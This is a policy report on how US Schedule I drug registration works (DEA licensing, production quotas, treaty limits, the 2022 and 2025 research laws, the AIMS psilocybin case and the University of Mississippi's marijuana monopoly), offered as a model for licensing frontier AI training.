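# Schedule I drug registration as a model for a licensing ban on frontier AI training

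## How Schedule I bans a drug and licenses exceptions

The Controlled Substances Act (CSA), which the US Congress passed in 1970, sorts drugs into five lists, called schedules, and forbids people to handle them except as it authorizes. Schedule I is the strictest. A drug on it has almost no lawful use outside research, and only people with a federal permission, called a registration, may make, distribute or study it. The Act therefore bears on whether a law can ban an activity almost completely, license a few exceptions, and keep those exceptions both safe and useful. Marijuana is the best-known test. For about half a century the University of Mississippi was the only lawful source of the drug for American researchers, and would-be competitors fought that arrangement in hearings and in court.

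Some people now propose a similarly structured ban on frontier AI training, the computation that produces the most capable general-purpose AI models. The law would allow only one authorized developer to do this training.

### A prohibition with registered exceptions

Congress began to regulate the domestic narcotics trade in earnest with the Harrison Narcotics Tax Act of 1914, and over the following decades it brought marijuana, depressants, stimulants and hallucinogens under control as well. In 1970, the CSA replaced nearly all of these laws with a single framework, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Controlled Substances Act (CSA)* (2025). Congress stated in the Act that many controlled drugs have a legitimate medical purpose, but that their illegal manufacture, sale and use do substantial harm to public health.

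The Controlled Substances Act has two overlapping sets of rules. Its trafficking provisions make it a crime to manufacture, distribute or dispense a controlled drug (21 U.S.C. 841), or to possess one (21 U.S.C. 844), outside the authorized system. Its registration provisions govern the people inside that system. These activities are illegal unless the Act authorizes them. The Supreme Court described this as a closed regulatory scheme in 2005, and the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, repeated the description in *Craker v. Drug Enforcement Administration* (2013), a case about a professor who wanted to grow marijuana for research.

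Someone who breaks the trafficking provisions faces large fines and long prison sentences. A registrant who breaks a registration rule usually commits no crime, though serious violations can bring fines and even short prison terms. Registration therefore also moves its holder out of the ordinary reach of the criminal law and under the oversight of a regulator, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which is part of the Justice Department. The Act gives its powers to the Attorney General, who has delegated registration and scheduling to the DEA.

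The ban generally covers only listed substances. Congress excluded alcohol and tobacco from the Act by name, along with hemp, which is cannabis with no more than 0.3 percent of the main intoxicating compound by dry weight. Chemists can also design new molecules that no schedule lists, so Congress narrowed this gap with a rule on analogues. The law treats an unlisted substance as a Schedule I drug if it lacks approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), resembles a Schedule I or II drug closely enough in structure or effect, and is intended for human consumption. Ingredients face lighter rules. Firms that sell certain chemicals useful for making drugs, such as ephedrine, must record and report their sales and obey limits on how much one buyer can purchase.

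### The three findings behind Schedule I

A drug belongs in Schedule I if three things are true of it: people are highly likely to abuse it, American medicine does not currently accept it as a treatment, and it is not accepted as safe even when a doctor supervises its use. Congress itself put marijuana in Schedule I in 1970, at first provisionally, after the Assistant Secretary of Health asked for that placement until certain studies were complete.

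Accepted medical use, rather than danger alone, separates Schedule I from Schedule II, the next schedule down. Cocaine and fentanyl are in Schedule II because they have accepted medical uses, while many of fentanyl's unapproved chemical relatives are in Schedule I. Doctors may prescribe Schedule II drugs, but nobody may prescribe a Schedule I drug. Producing, dispensing or possessing one is legal only in a federally approved scientific study.

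In 2001 DEA refused a petition to move marijuana out of Schedule I, and the FDA's advice in that case shows how officials apply the criteria. The FDA cited a long record of use as evidence of abuse and called marijuana the most frequently used illicit drug. It noted that no marijuana product was approved for medical use, and it concluded that nobody had shown an acceptable level of safety even under supervision. *Lyle E. Craker; Denial of Application* (Federal Register, 2009), DEA's decision against the professor in the First Circuit case, includes this advice in its findings. The conclusions on medical use and safety rest on missing evidence, which clinical research could in principle supply. But anyone who does such research on a Schedule I drug needs a registration and a lawful source of the drug, so a drug's chance of leaving the schedule depends partly on how well the licensed exceptions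 work.

### Who registers, and what registration requires

Anyone who manufactures, distributes or dispenses a controlled drug must register with DEA unless an exemption applies. Manufacturing includes growing marijuana, and distributors supply drugs to other registrants. The Act classes researchers with permission to study a controlled drug as "practitioners", along with doctors, pharmacies and hospitals. Schedule I researchers register under different criteria from manufacturers. Patients don't need to register for drugs they have lawfully obtained.

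A registration covers only the activities named in it, and a firm needs a separate one for each principal place of business where it handles controlled drugs. Manufacturers and distributors must renew every year, while practitioners who dispense drugs may hold a registration for up to three years. Nobody may transfer a registration without DEA's written consent.

Registrants must take steps to prevent diversion, the movement of drugs from lawful to unlawful channels. They take a full inventory every two years and record whatever they make, receive, sell or dispose of. With limited exceptions, a Schedule I or II drug may be transferred only on a written order from the recipient, and a copy of the order goes to DEA. Manufacturers and distributors must keep these drugs in a safe, steel cabinet or vault of specified construction and let as few employees as possible into the storage area. Under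 its regulations, DEA intends to inspect every Schedule I and II manufacturer once a year. If all of these controls work, some registrant can account for every gram from its manufacture until it is dispensed, used in research or destroyed.

A drug with an accepted medical use passes through a chain of registrants, from the manufacturer to a distributor and then to a pharmacy, which fills prescriptions from registered doctors. A Schedule I drug cannot be prescribed, so its lawful customers are researchers. Its manufacturer therefore has a small market, whose size depends on how many studies the government allows.

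### The public interest test for manufacturers

A firm that wants to manufacture a Schedule I or II drug must pass the test in 21 U.S.C. 823(a). The wording is mandatory in form: the Attorney General "shall register" an applicant if he finds the registration consistent with the public interest and with certain treaty obligations. In a hearing on an application, however, the burden of proof lies on the applicant. To judge the public interest, DEA must weigh six factors:

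1. the maintenance of effective controls against diversion, by limiting the import and bulk manufacture of the drug to a certain number of establishments;
2. compliance with state and local law;
3. the promotion of technical advances in making these drugs, and the development of new ones;
4. any convictions of the applicant under federal or state laws on making, distributing or dispensing them;
5. the applicant's past experience in manufacturing controlled drugs, and the existence of effective control against diversion in its establishment;
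6. other factors relevant to and consistent with public health and safety.

For most of these factors, DEA judges whether the applicant is law-abiding, experienced, secure and technically useful, much as any licensing authority would. The first factor concerns the whole industry, so a firm with a spotless record and an excellent vault may still fail on it if enough other firms already make the drug.

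It aims to keep drugs within "legitimate medical, scientific, research, or industrial channels" by limiting bulk manufacture to "a number of establishments" that "can produce an adequate and uninterrupted supply" of the drug "under adequately competitive conditions" for legitimate purposes. Congress did not specify the number. The word "limiting" favors fewer manufacturers, since each additional one is another place from which drugs can leak. The supply and competition clauses favor more, since a single manufacturer may fail or fall short and faces no competition on price or quality.

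The factor does not define "adequate" or "adequately competitive." An official who counts only government-approved studies may find the supply ample, while a scientist whose study was never approved may find it inadequate. Competition might mean several firms selling at once, or several firms bidding every few years for one contract. It is also unclear when DEA must consider supply and competition at all. According to the Federal Register notice, the agency had at times considered them in every case and at other times skipped them once it was satisfied with an applicant's controls against diversion. This inconsistency was central to the dispute over a second marijuana farm.

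The test for Schedules III, IV and V, the less dangerous drugs, helps to show what the first factor means. The First Circuit noted that Congress gave those schedules the same list of factors but left out the words about limiting the number of manufacturers and about competitive conditions. DEA must still consider whether a would-be maker of a Schedule III drug can prevent diversion, but nothing in the wording suggests that it may refuse an applicant because the market already has enough makers. DEA argued that this difference showed Congress had chosen to control Schedules I and II by capping the number of firms.

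The law that the CSA replaced, the Narcotics Manufacturing Act of 1960, told officials to limit manufacturers to "the smallest number of establishments" that could produce an adequate and uninterrupted supply. It did not mention competition. In 1970 Congress dropped the words "smallest number" and added the requirement of adequately competitive conditions. DEA concluded in 2009 that the change raised the possible number of manufacturers but kept a ceiling, because the word "limiting" survived. That seems a fair account of the text, but the change is still evidence against the idea that the CSA calls for a single producer by default, since Congress replaced a formula that pointed towards the fewest possible producers with a looser one. The Justice Department took a similar view in its written testimony on the 1970 bill, saying that control was the primary objective but that officials could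 license additional manufacturers if these did not significantly affect it.

### Yearly production quotas

DEA limits how much manufacturers produce as well as how many there are. Under 21 U.S.C. 826, it sets an aggregate production quota each year that caps national output of each Schedule I and II drug, then divides that total into individual quotas for the registered manufacturers that want to make the drug. DEA must reduce a firm's share where necessary to prevent oversupply, and it can change the totals during the year. In April 2020, it raised quotas for certain Schedule II drugs to meet the needs of the COVID-19 pandemic. For some opioid medicines, it must also estimate how much is diverted from lawful channels and cut the quota accordingly. Imports are likewise limited to the amounts necessary for the country's medical, scientific and other legitimate needs.

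Quotas weaken one argument for keeping the number of manufacturers low. DEA argued in 2009 that too many bulk suppliers raise the risk of oversupply, which in turn raises the risk of diversion. But DEA already sets how much each supplier may produce, so ten growers under a fixed national quota need not produce more than one would. The stronger reason to have few manufacturers is that each one adds sites, staff and shipments for DEA to watch, and quotas don't remove the risks these bring. How much this matters depends on the drug and the size of the market, since a few kilograms of research marijuana pose a different problem from a national supply of opioid tablets.

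Quotas and the cap on the number of manufacturers apply only to drugs in Schedules I and II. If a drug moves from Schedule II to Schedule III, the government no longer limits how much is made or how many companies can make it, but its manufacturers must still register, keep records and secure their stock.

### How a drug changes schedule

Congress can place a drug in a schedule by passing a statute, without making any scientific findings. In 2012 it added two synthetic stimulants and a group of synthetic cannabis-like compounds to Schedule I, and in 2020 it temporarily added a broad class of fentanyl analogues.

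The ordinary administrative route is much longer. DEA can start the process itself, at the request of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), or on a petition from any interested party. Before proposing a rule, DEA must ask HHS for a scientific and medical evaluation, which in practice the FDA prepares. The FDA considers, among other things, the drug's potential for abuse and dependence, its pharmacological effects, the state of scientific knowledge and the risk to public health, and then recommends a schedule or no control. DEA must accept the FDA's scientific and medical findings, and it may not schedule the drug if the FDA recommends against control. Otherwise DEA makes its own findings on abuse, medical use and dependence, publishes a proposal, takes comments and offers a hearing before the rule becomes final. The losing side can then go to court, which must uphold DEA's findings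 of fact if substantial evidence supports them.

Reclassifying a drug takes years. Plaintiffs in a 2019 case documented an average delay of about nine years in deciding petitions to reclassify drugs, according to the appeals court's opinion, which the Congressional Research Service quotes. Marijuana's review moved faster than that average when a president pressed for it, but it was still slow. President Biden ordered the review in October 2022, and the Justice Department proposed a move to Schedule III in May 2024, but the hearing was still pending in January 2025.

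Adding a drug to Schedule I can be far quicker. Since 1984 DEA has been able to place a substance there temporarily to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety. It must give 30 days' notice, and it need consider only the history and pattern of abuse, the scale of that abuse and the risk to public health. The order lasts up to two years, with a possible third if permanent proceedings are under way, and the CSA bars judicial review of it. There is no matching emergency procedure for removing a drug. A legislature may have good reason for that asymmetry when a new synthetic opioid is killing people, but it also makes a mistaken placement hard to undo.

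A drug can also be scheduled because of a treaty. If an international agreement requires controls that a drug does not yet have, DEA must place the drug by order in whichever schedule it considers most appropriate for meeting the obligation, without the usual findings or procedure. Congress framed this power as a way to bring American law up to treaty standards, but in April 2026 the Justice Department used it to loosen controls. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Justice Eases Control of Medical Marijuana* (2026) explains that the department's order moved marijuana in FDA-approved drug products and marijuana under a state medical licence to Schedule III. Relying partly on the treaty power let the department skip the usual notice and comment, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's note *DEA Downschedules State Medical Marijuana to Schedule III*. Other marijuana, including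 bulk marijuana, stayed in Schedule I.

### The Single Convention as a condition of registration

The treaty is the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, a 1961 United Nations agreement that took effect for the United States on June 24, 1967. It requires its parties to restrict narcotic drugs, including cannabis, to medical and scientific purposes and to punish other dealings in them. It does not require any country to allow cannabis growing, but a country that does must follow article 28, which applies article 23's controls on the opium poppy to cannabis.

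Article 23 requires a government agency to control both cultivation and trade. *Licensing Marijuana Cultivation in Compliance with the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs* (2018), an opinion by the Department of Justice's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), reproduces its text. The agency must designate the areas and plots where growing is allowed. Only cultivators it licenses may grow, and each licence must state how much land it covers. Cultivators must deliver their total crop to the agency, which must buy it and take physical possession no later than four months after the harvest ends. The agency has the exclusive right to import, export, trade wholesale and keep stocks. A single agency must carry out all these functions if the country's constitution permits.

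A government need not extend its exclusive trading right to "medicinal opium" or opium preparations, and article 28 applies the same exception to medicinal cannabis and cannabis preparations. The government must still buy and collect crops grown for those purposes. DEA and its own administrative law judge later disagreed over what counts as medicinal for cannabis, which has no accepted medical use under American law.

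Article 23 gives the state a monopoly of the wholesale trade but does not limit how many farms may grow the crop. A country could license twenty growers, buy all their harvests and resell them through one office. In its opinion, OLC assumes there can be several growers when it refers to DEA purchasing the crop "of each licensee", and it adds that there may be more than one way to meet the treaty's terms. The first public interest factor regulates the number of producers and the conditions among them, so it is compatible, at least on paper, with a convention that regulates who takes the harvested crop. Growers could still compete, but they would all be selling to a single buyer.

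Section 823(a) applies these articles to individual applicants. It lets the Attorney General register a manufacturer only if the registration is consistent with the public interest and with American obligations under treaties "in effect on May 1, 1971". The Single Convention had by then bound the United States for almost four years. Before registering a marijuana grower, DEA must therefore find that the registration is consistent with the treaty, and it cannot waive this requirement even for an applicant who does well on all six factors.

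DEA's ordinary licensing already met some of the treaty's terms. A grower must register every year for each location, and DEA sets its quota, so the agency was in effect designating the land and licensing the cultivators. For buying the harvest and running the wholesale trade, however, the government relied on a contract between the University of Mississippi and the National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA), the federal research institute that paid for the crop. OLC concluded in 2018 that this arrangement did not meet the treaty's requirements.

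An applicant to grow marijuana must therefore satisfy both the convention and the public interest test. In 2013 the First Circuit upheld DEA's refusal on the public interest test alone, so it did not need to interpret the convention.

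## What a Schedule I researcher may do

Manufacturers of Schedule I drugs must pass the public interest test. The researchers who buy from them go through a different process, in which the government reviews both the researcher and each study.

### One application, from form to renewal

Suppose a university psychiatrist wants to give psilocybin, the hallucinogen in certain mushrooms, to volunteers with depression. She may already have a registration to prescribe Schedule II to V drugs, but it doesn't cover psilocybin, which is in Schedule I. DEA's *Researcher's Manual* (2022), a guide for applicants, describes two kinds of research registration, one for Schedule I and one for Schedules II to V. A scientist who works with both groups needs both registrations.

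She applies on DEA Form 225, usually online, and pays a nonrefundable fee, though employees of public universities are exempt. The attached documents take most of the work. She must already hold whatever licence her state requires, and her university must have authorized the research. Because she plans to dose people, she also needs approval from an institutional review board, which checks the ethics of human studies, and an active investigational new drug application (IND), which lets a sponsor test an unapproved drug on people under FDA rules. An animal study would instead need approval from an animal care committee. Work on cells or chemical synthesis may need neither kind of approval, but it still needs a research protocol.

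The protocol sets out her qualifications, the purpose of the research, the number and species of subjects, the dose, and the duration and place of the study. She must say how much psilocybin she needs, justify the amount and name the source. She must also explain how she will store and dispense the drug to prevent diversion. DEA can later compare her orders and her stock with the amount in the protocol. Researchers on Schedule II to V drugs do not have to submit a protocol with their applications.

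Several agencies then review much the same plan. The FDA has 30 days for its first review of an IND, which covers the drug's quality, the investigators' qualifications and the protection of volunteers, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's advisory *President Biden Signs Bill Clearing the Way for Medical Cannabis Research* (2022). HHS separately reviews the merit of the study in a Schedule I application. Schedule II to V researchers skip that step, according to King & Spalding's client alert *DEA's Proposed Rule to Reschedule Marijuana Could Reduce Obstacles to Medical Research* (2024). HHS has delegated its part to the FDA, as Judge Marsha Berzon (2025) noted in *AIMS v. USDEA*, a Ninth Circuit decision about psilocybin. The FDA can therefore examine one trial twice, once as a drug test and once as part of the researcher's registration. Until 2025, DEA also had to approve every protocol,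 including those the FDA was reviewing, according to Ropes & Gray's alert *HALT Fentanyl Act* (2025).

DEA also inspects the research site. A researcher already registered for other drugs still needs a separate inspection for Schedule I, according to the CITI Program, which trains research staff in ethics and compliance. State drug agencies or pharmacy boards often review the protocol as well.

DEA can refuse an applicant who has falsified the form, has been convicted of a drug felony or has lost her state licence. It can also refuse on public interest grounds, after considering the state licensing board's recommendation, the applicant's experience, her convictions, her compliance with drug laws and any other conduct that may threaten public health. Unlike the test for manufacturers, this one does not consider the number of existing registrants.

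Once registered, the psychiatrist orders psilocybin on DEA Form 222 or its electronic equivalent and keeps copies of her orders for two years. She must renew her registration every year, each time signing a statement that the protocol, the drugs and the amounts have not changed. If she only needs more psilocybin, she may buy it as soon as DEA confirms that it has received her request. To add a second drug or go beyond the approved study, she files a supplemental protocol, which DEA handles like a new one.

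A Schedule I researcher may make or import the drug herself if her protocol provides for it, and she may pass some to other registered researchers, but she may not use a research registration to develop a product. DEA's training slides, *Research vs. Manufacturing*, classify working out a synthesis route as research and making dosage forms for clinical trials as manufacturing, which needs its own registration. The capsules for a psilocybin trial will therefore usually come from a registered manufacturer, so the trial depends on how many manufacturers DEA registers and how much it lets them make.

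### Reported delays

Researchers reported waiting more than a year for a new Schedule I registration, according to Arnold & Porter. In 2021 the CITI Program called the process lengthy and complicated, even though DEA had opened a dedicated web portal for it. These reports are good evidence that some applications took a very long time, but neither source gives an average wait or estimates how many scientists gave up.

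Delay may also have limited what doctors know about marijuana. King & Spalding attributes the shortage of randomized trials to the Schedule I restrictions. Most of the data comes from observational studies, in which researchers watch what users do and cannot easily separate the drug's effects from other influences.

In September 2021 the White House drug policy office recommended that Congress bring the registration process for Schedule I research closer to the one for Schedule II. Congress has since changed the rules twice, first for marijuana and then for every Schedule I drug.

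### The 2022 marijuana research law

The Medical Marijuana and Cannabidiol Research Expansion Act, signed on December 2, 2022, left marijuana in Schedule I but restricted how DEA may handle applications to study it. DEA must accept a protocol that the FDA has cleared through an investigational new drug application, or that the National Institutes of Health or another federal agency that funds research has approved. Applicants without such clearance or approval can still use DEA's ordinary protocol process.

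The Act also gives DEA 60 days to approve a complete application or ask for more information. After DEA receives that information, it has 30 days to approve the application or refuse it with written reasons.

Researchers can now make some changes to a marijuana study without telling DEA. They must still report changes to the marijuana's quantity, type or source, or to the conditions in which they store, track or administer it. A new security arrangement counts as approved after 30 days unless DEA objects, and a new quantity counts as approved after 10 days. Researchers had complained that DEA's security demands were burdensome and inconsistent, so Congress specified a "securely locked, substantially constructed cabinet" and barred DEA from demanding more for marijuana than for other Schedule I and II drugs. The Act also protects universities that feared losing federal money under an older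 law against drugs on campus.

### The 2025 law for all Schedule I drugs

The Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act (HALT Fentanyl Act) became law on July 16, 2025, mainly to put a broad class of fentanyl's chemical relatives in Schedule I permanently. The class includes thousands of chemicals, many with unknown effects and medical value, according to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025). Congress therefore had reason to make research on them easier while banning them, and it extended the easier rules to every Schedule I drug.

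The *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025) replaces DEA's approval of the protocol with a notice for many studies. The research must be under an active IND, or HHS, the Defense Department or the Department of Veterans Affairs must conduct or fund at least part of it. The researcher sends DEA the name of the drug, the quantity, the grant or IND number and evidence that state law allows the work. If she already has a registration for Schedule I or II research, she may begin 30 days after sending the notice. Otherwise, DEA must treat the notice as a sufficient application and, within 45 days, either register her or serve an order to show cause, the formal step that begins a refusal.

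The psychiatrist with the psilocybin trial could now take this route, because her trial has an IND. She would no longer need DEA to approve her protocol or HHS to review it a second time, since the new route applies despite the ordinary registration rules. But a scientist who uses a private foundation's money to study psilocybin in mice has neither an IND nor federal funding, so he must still file a full protocol and wait.

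The Act removed several smaller obstacles as well:

- Colleagues at one institution can work under a single researcher's registration if she names them to DEA and accepts responsibility for what they do with the drug. DEA has 30 days to object.
- One registration can cover several sites in the same city or county if one institution controls them all.
- A registered researcher who adds a drug from the same schedule, or a less strict one, does not need a new inspection, though DEA may still inspect if it sees a risk of diversion.
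- Researchers can make small quantities of a drug for their own study after notifying DEA, and they can develop dosage forms in order to apply for an IND. They may not grow marijuana under this provision.

Under another provision, when a drug enters Schedule I in the middle of a study, a researcher who already has a Schedule I registration may continue if she applies to add the drug within 90 days. She must stop only if she withdraws the application or DEA moves to refuse it. If DEA moves to refuse it, she can have a hearing within 45 days. The provision does not protect researchers without a Schedule I registration.

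In a dispute from October 2026, the campaign group Students for Sensible Drug Policy, two young scientists and a drug developer requested a hearing on DEA's proposal to put five psychedelic compounds in Schedule I. The group's press release, *Scientists Launch Legal Challenge to DEA's Proposed Psychedelic Scheduling* (2026), describes the work of Benjamin Cummings, who has spent about six years studying how psychedelics act on a serotonin receptor. He found that one of the five compounds has anti-inflammatory effects that a close relative, also on the list, lacks. The group says Schedule I would create new barriers to such research. The 2025 Act largely resolves that complaint for scientists who already have a Schedule I registration, but newcomers would have to register before they could continue.

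### What DEA has carried out

The HALT Fentanyl Act took effect on the day it was signed, whether or not DEA had written rules for it. Congress told DEA to issue rules within six months, by January 16, 2026, and allowed it to put them into force before taking comments. DEA missed the deadline. *The HALT Fentanyl Act* (2026), a set of questions and answers from the advocacy group BrainFutures dated February 9, reported that the agency had published no rules or guidance. Researchers therefore did not know how or where to send the notices the Act allows.

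Nine months later, there was still little sign of a rule. DEA (2026) lists rules and notices from June 8 to November 6, and none has a title that refers to the research provisions of the 2022 or 2025 Act, though the list would not include a rule issued between February and early June. DEA has applied at least one part of the 2025 Act. When it put the synthetic drug CUMYL-PEGACLONE in Schedule I in May 2026, it let existing Schedule I researchers continue their work if they applied within 90 days, according to a summary of the rule in PolicyRisk's *DEA Bans Bizarre Chemical*.

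The 2022 Act needed less from DEA. Arnold & Porter judged that it was largely self-executing and that DEA had to issue regulations only on protocol changes, by the end of 2023. But in March 2025, DEA's web page for applicants, *Schedule I Controlled Substances Research Information*, still directed them to the 2022 manual, which lacks the new deadlines because DEA finished it about six months before the Act passed.

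The two time limits in the 2025 Act also differ in force. A registered researcher may start work after 30 days even if DEA has not acted. DEA must act on a newcomer's application within 45 days, but she is not registered automatically if it misses that limit. Ropes & Gray found another possible weakness. The Act requires DEA to publish any special process it adopts for a particular drug, and DEA could, at least in theory, treat that requirement as permission to impose stricter terms.

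### A doctor who wanted to treat patients

These reforms made research easier, but none of them let a doctor use a Schedule I drug simply to treat someone. Sunil Aggarwal, co-director of the Advanced Integrative Medical Science Institute (AIMS), a cancer clinic in Seattle, tried to get psilocybin for some of his late-stage cancer patients, who suffer from anxiety and depression. He was registered to prescribe Schedule II to V drugs but not to do Schedule I research, and he could find no supplier willing to provide the drug.

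Aggarwal relied on the Right to Try Act of 2018, which amended the law that the FDA administers. Under the Act, patients who have a life-threatening illness, have exhausted approved treatments and cannot join a trial may ask a drug's sponsor for an unapproved drug that has completed the first phase of testing. The FDA does not have to approve the request. The DEA did not dispute that psilocybin was eligible.

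In January 2021 Aggarwal's lawyer asked DEA how it would accommodate the Right to Try Act. DEA replied that the Act waived nothing in the CSA and that he could apply to register as a researcher. The clinic went to court, but in 2022 the Ninth Circuit dismissed the case because DEA had only given information and had not made a final decision.

AIMS then asked DEA to authorize psilocybin for two terminally ill patients, to give Aggarwal immunity from prosecution and, if he needed a registration, to waive it. For the waiver, it cited 21 U.S.C. 822(d), which lets DEA waive registration by regulation for certain manufacturers, distributors or dispensers if it finds this "consistent with the public health and safety." The clinic argued that the research route defeated the purpose of the Right to Try Act, because DEA would send his application to the FDA and so bring back the FDA approval that Congress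 had removed. AIMS suggested that DEA could instead set conditions against diversion in a written agreement with him.

DEA refused in August 2022. It said that the Right to Try Act gave it no power to waive the CSA, that AIMS had not proposed the text or even the scope of a waiver, and that giving patients psilocybin outside research was inconsistent with public health and safety. For the last point, it cited the findings that put a drug in Schedule I. It again invited Aggarwal to apply as a researcher.

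On February 13, 2025, three Ninth Circuit judges unanimously upheld the refusal. Berzon, who wrote the opinion, first noted that the Right to Try Act exempts drugs only from listed rules on labelling, marketing, approval and clinical trials. The CSA is not on the list, so Aggarwal still had to register.

The court also accepted that DEA could not properly assess the waiver. In its letter, AIMS asked in some places for an exemption for Aggarwal alone, and in others for all physicians like him. It wrote that psilocybin had shown "enormous promise in early clinical trials", but gave no safety information, no treatment plan and no controls that Aggarwal would adopt. Because the proposal had so little detail, the judges thought DEA could reasonably rely on the view of psilocybin that Congress had written into the CSA.

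AIMS argued that DEA had made exceptions before. Its best example was Epidiolex, a seizure medicine derived from cannabis. Before the FDA approved it, more than 300 children received it under an FDA program that gives seriously ill patients access to experimental drugs. But the doctors who gave it to them were registered as Schedule I researchers. The clinic also cited companies that collect and destroy unwanted drugs, but the court found that DEA had required them to register too.

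The Epidiolex case shows how far the research exception reaches. Those doctors could lawfully treat sick children because they had registered and worked under FDA oversight. Aggarwal also wanted to treat sick people, but outside any approved research. The exception therefore covers only work done under a registration and an approved protocol, even when the patient is dying and the doctor has good intentions. DEA has allowed some religious use of peyote and other Schedule I drugs, but Berzon noted that different legal standards apply to religion.

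The judges asked only whether DEA had given a reasonable explanation, because courts review an agency's refusal to write a new rule very deferentially. They did not hold that DEA could never grant a waiver for treatment. Still, DEA's argument from the Schedule I findings would apply to every drug in the schedule, and if a court accepted it on its own, no doctor could ever force DEA to reconsider. The judges also gave weight to the vagueness of the request, so they did not settle whether a clinic that offered safety data, a dosing plan and proper storage would succeed.

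The more direct way to bring psilocybin into ordinary medicine is to move it out of Schedule I. Aggarwal petitioned for that as well, and in October 2023 the Ninth Circuit found DEA's reasons for refusing inadequate and sent the petition back to the agency. In April 2026 President Trump ordered the FDA to prioritize its review of certain psychedelics, but all of them stayed in Schedule I (Newsmax, *Trump Moves to Reschedule Pot, Fast-Track Psychedelics*, 2026).

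The treaty power that the Justice Department used for marijuana that month is unlikely to help with psilocybin. According to the National Law Review's *What the Marijuana Rescheduling Order Means for Psychedelics* (2026), that power covers treaties in force in October 1970, and psilocybin falls under a convention signed in 1971. FDA approval would not be enough by itself either. Johnson and Arora point out in *Beware the Bifurcated Schedule for Psychedelics* that the government would still have to move the approved product out of Schedule I before doctors could prescribe it. That step can be quick, since a 2015 law gives DEA 90 days to reschedule a newly approved drug. DEA rescheduled Epidiolex after the FDA approved it in 2018, and had removed it from the schedules altogether by 2020.

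### The case for strict review

The best argument for strict review is that a person who wants to use or sell a Schedule I drug could easily claim to be studying it, and registration would give that person legal access to a drug that almost nobody else may possess. A protocol makes the applicant say in advance how much she needs and why, so a scientific reviewer has a chance to notice when the amount or the design makes no sense.

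Aggarwal's request supports this argument. The Right to Try Act had already removed the need for FDA approval, so his registration as a researcher would have been the last federal check on how he used psilocybin with dying patients. He asked DEA to drop that check too, and supported the request with one sentence about promising early trials. If DEA had agreed, it would have had little basis for refusing other doctors with similar hopes for other drugs.

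But this argument supports only one competent review of each study. When the FDA has cleared a trial or a federal health agency has chosen to fund it, someone has already checked that the research is real. DEA's own concern is diversion, which depends mainly on how much of the drug a researcher has, where she keeps it and whether her records match her stock.

The 2025 Act keeps those controls. Researchers who use the notice route may possess only the amounts they have reported, must have state authority, and are still subject to DEA inspection. Congress also kept the full protocol review for studies that no federal agency has cleared or funded, where the case for it is strongest. For an experienced registrant whose trial the FDA had already cleared, the old system mostly added another review of the same plan.

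## The University of Mississippi as sole legal marijuana grower

A scientist who gets through registration still has to obtain the drug. Until 2021, scientists studying marijuana had to rely on one farm, run by the National Center for Natural Products Research (the National Center) at the University of Mississippi.

### A contract older than the Controlled Substances Act

In 1968, two years before Congress passed the CSA, DEA's predecessor, the Bureau of Narcotics and Dangerous Drugs, licensed the University of Mississippi to grow marijuana, according to Craker's *Memorandum in Support of Registration to Manufacture Marijuana*. Craker sent the memorandum to DEA in 2016 with a second application to grow the drug. The federal supply contract also began in 1968, and no other institution has ever won it, according to the university's *Marijuana Research*.

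The University of Mississippi kept its monopoly because two agencies made separate decisions that reinforced each other, though no statute named the university or limited the number of growers to one. DEA registered nobody else to supply researchers, and NIDA bought research marijuana through a single contract, which it always awarded to the university. A rival that won the contract would still have needed a DEA registration before planting, and DEA could tell an applicant without the contract, such as Craker, that the existing farm was enough.

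NIDA invited other bids, usually every five years. The university was the sole bidder in 2009, according to NIDA's statement in Newser. NIDA received more than one proposal for the contract that took effect in March 2015 but would not disclose how many or from whom, according to its *Information on Marijuana Farm Contract*. Any organization could apply, but the university had a large advantage because it already had the farm, staff, registration and more than 45 years of experience.

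When that five-year contract ended, NIDA extended it without competition, first to March 2022 and then, under an option, to March 2023, so one round of bidding covered eight years of supply. MJBizDaily's *University of Mississippi's federal pact for cannabis R&D to be renewed* (2020) described the planned extensions.

### How three institutions divided the work

DEA handled registration and set the production quota. Because the university was the only legal grower, the quota in practice limited only its crop. In 2014 DEA raised the quota from 21 kilograms to 650.

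NIDA held the contract and controlled what happened to the harvest. Under the 2015 contract, the National Center could ship marijuana to researchers only "as required by NIDA", according to the Department of Justice's Office of Legal Counsel. A NIDA official read monthly progress reports, evaluated the work and inspected samples.

The National Center grew, harvested, processed and analyzed the plants, stored them on campus in a facility that DEA had approved, and shipped them. It also made marijuana cigarettes, extracts and purified compounds, and developed methods for growing plants with particular chemical profiles. No federal agency ever took physical possession of the crop, which is one reason OLC found in 2018 that the arrangement breached the Single Convention.

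NIDA ordered and paid for the marijuana that researchers used. It based its orders on what it expected researchers to need, according to the University of Mississippi's *University Awarded New NIDA Contract* (2023). A scientist who wanted a stronger variety could ask NIDA for it, but she couldn't buy from another farm, and the grower had no commercial reason to compete for her business.

### Money and output

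The 2015 contract ran for one year, with four one-year options. News reports put its value at $68.8 million. The university called a reported figure of $69 million erroneous because it included every option NIDA might exercise. NIDA said its highest figure covered the costliest scenario, with a large rise in demand. It expected to spend closer to $8 million over the five years, according to HuffPost.

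Actual spending was close to that estimate. NIDA and the university both put it at about $1.5 million a year. NIH RePORTER, a federal database of research awards, lists $1,651,811 for fiscal year 2020, and its record for 2021, *Production, Analysis, and Distribution of Cannabis and Related Materials*, lists $1,653,207. In 2023 NIDA awarded the university a new five-year contract with a first work order of $2 million.

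The farm's output rose and fell with NIDA's orders. The university filled small orders from a 1,100-square-foot indoor room and large ones from a 12-acre field, according to HottyToddy (2023), a local news site. In 2014 Mahmoud ElSohly, who led the marijuana laboratory, said his team was preparing to grow 30,000 plants. Yet NIDA described demand as generally low, and in 2009 the DEA put the stock at more than 1,000 kilograms.

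Trials used little of this. In the main stages of the veterans' trial described below, 80 people could smoke at most 1.8 grams a day for three weeks, and 74 of them could do so for another three. At full use, those stages would have needed only about 6 kilograms. Researchers therefore objected mostly to the kind of marijuana the farm grew and to how long it took to get it.

### The extra review for marijuana

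In May 1999 HHS issued guidance on how it would provide marijuana for medical research. Under this guidance, a committee of the Public Health Service (PHS), the group of health agencies within HHS, reviewed the protocols of researchers outside government before NIDA would supply them with marijuana. No other Schedule I drug required this step.

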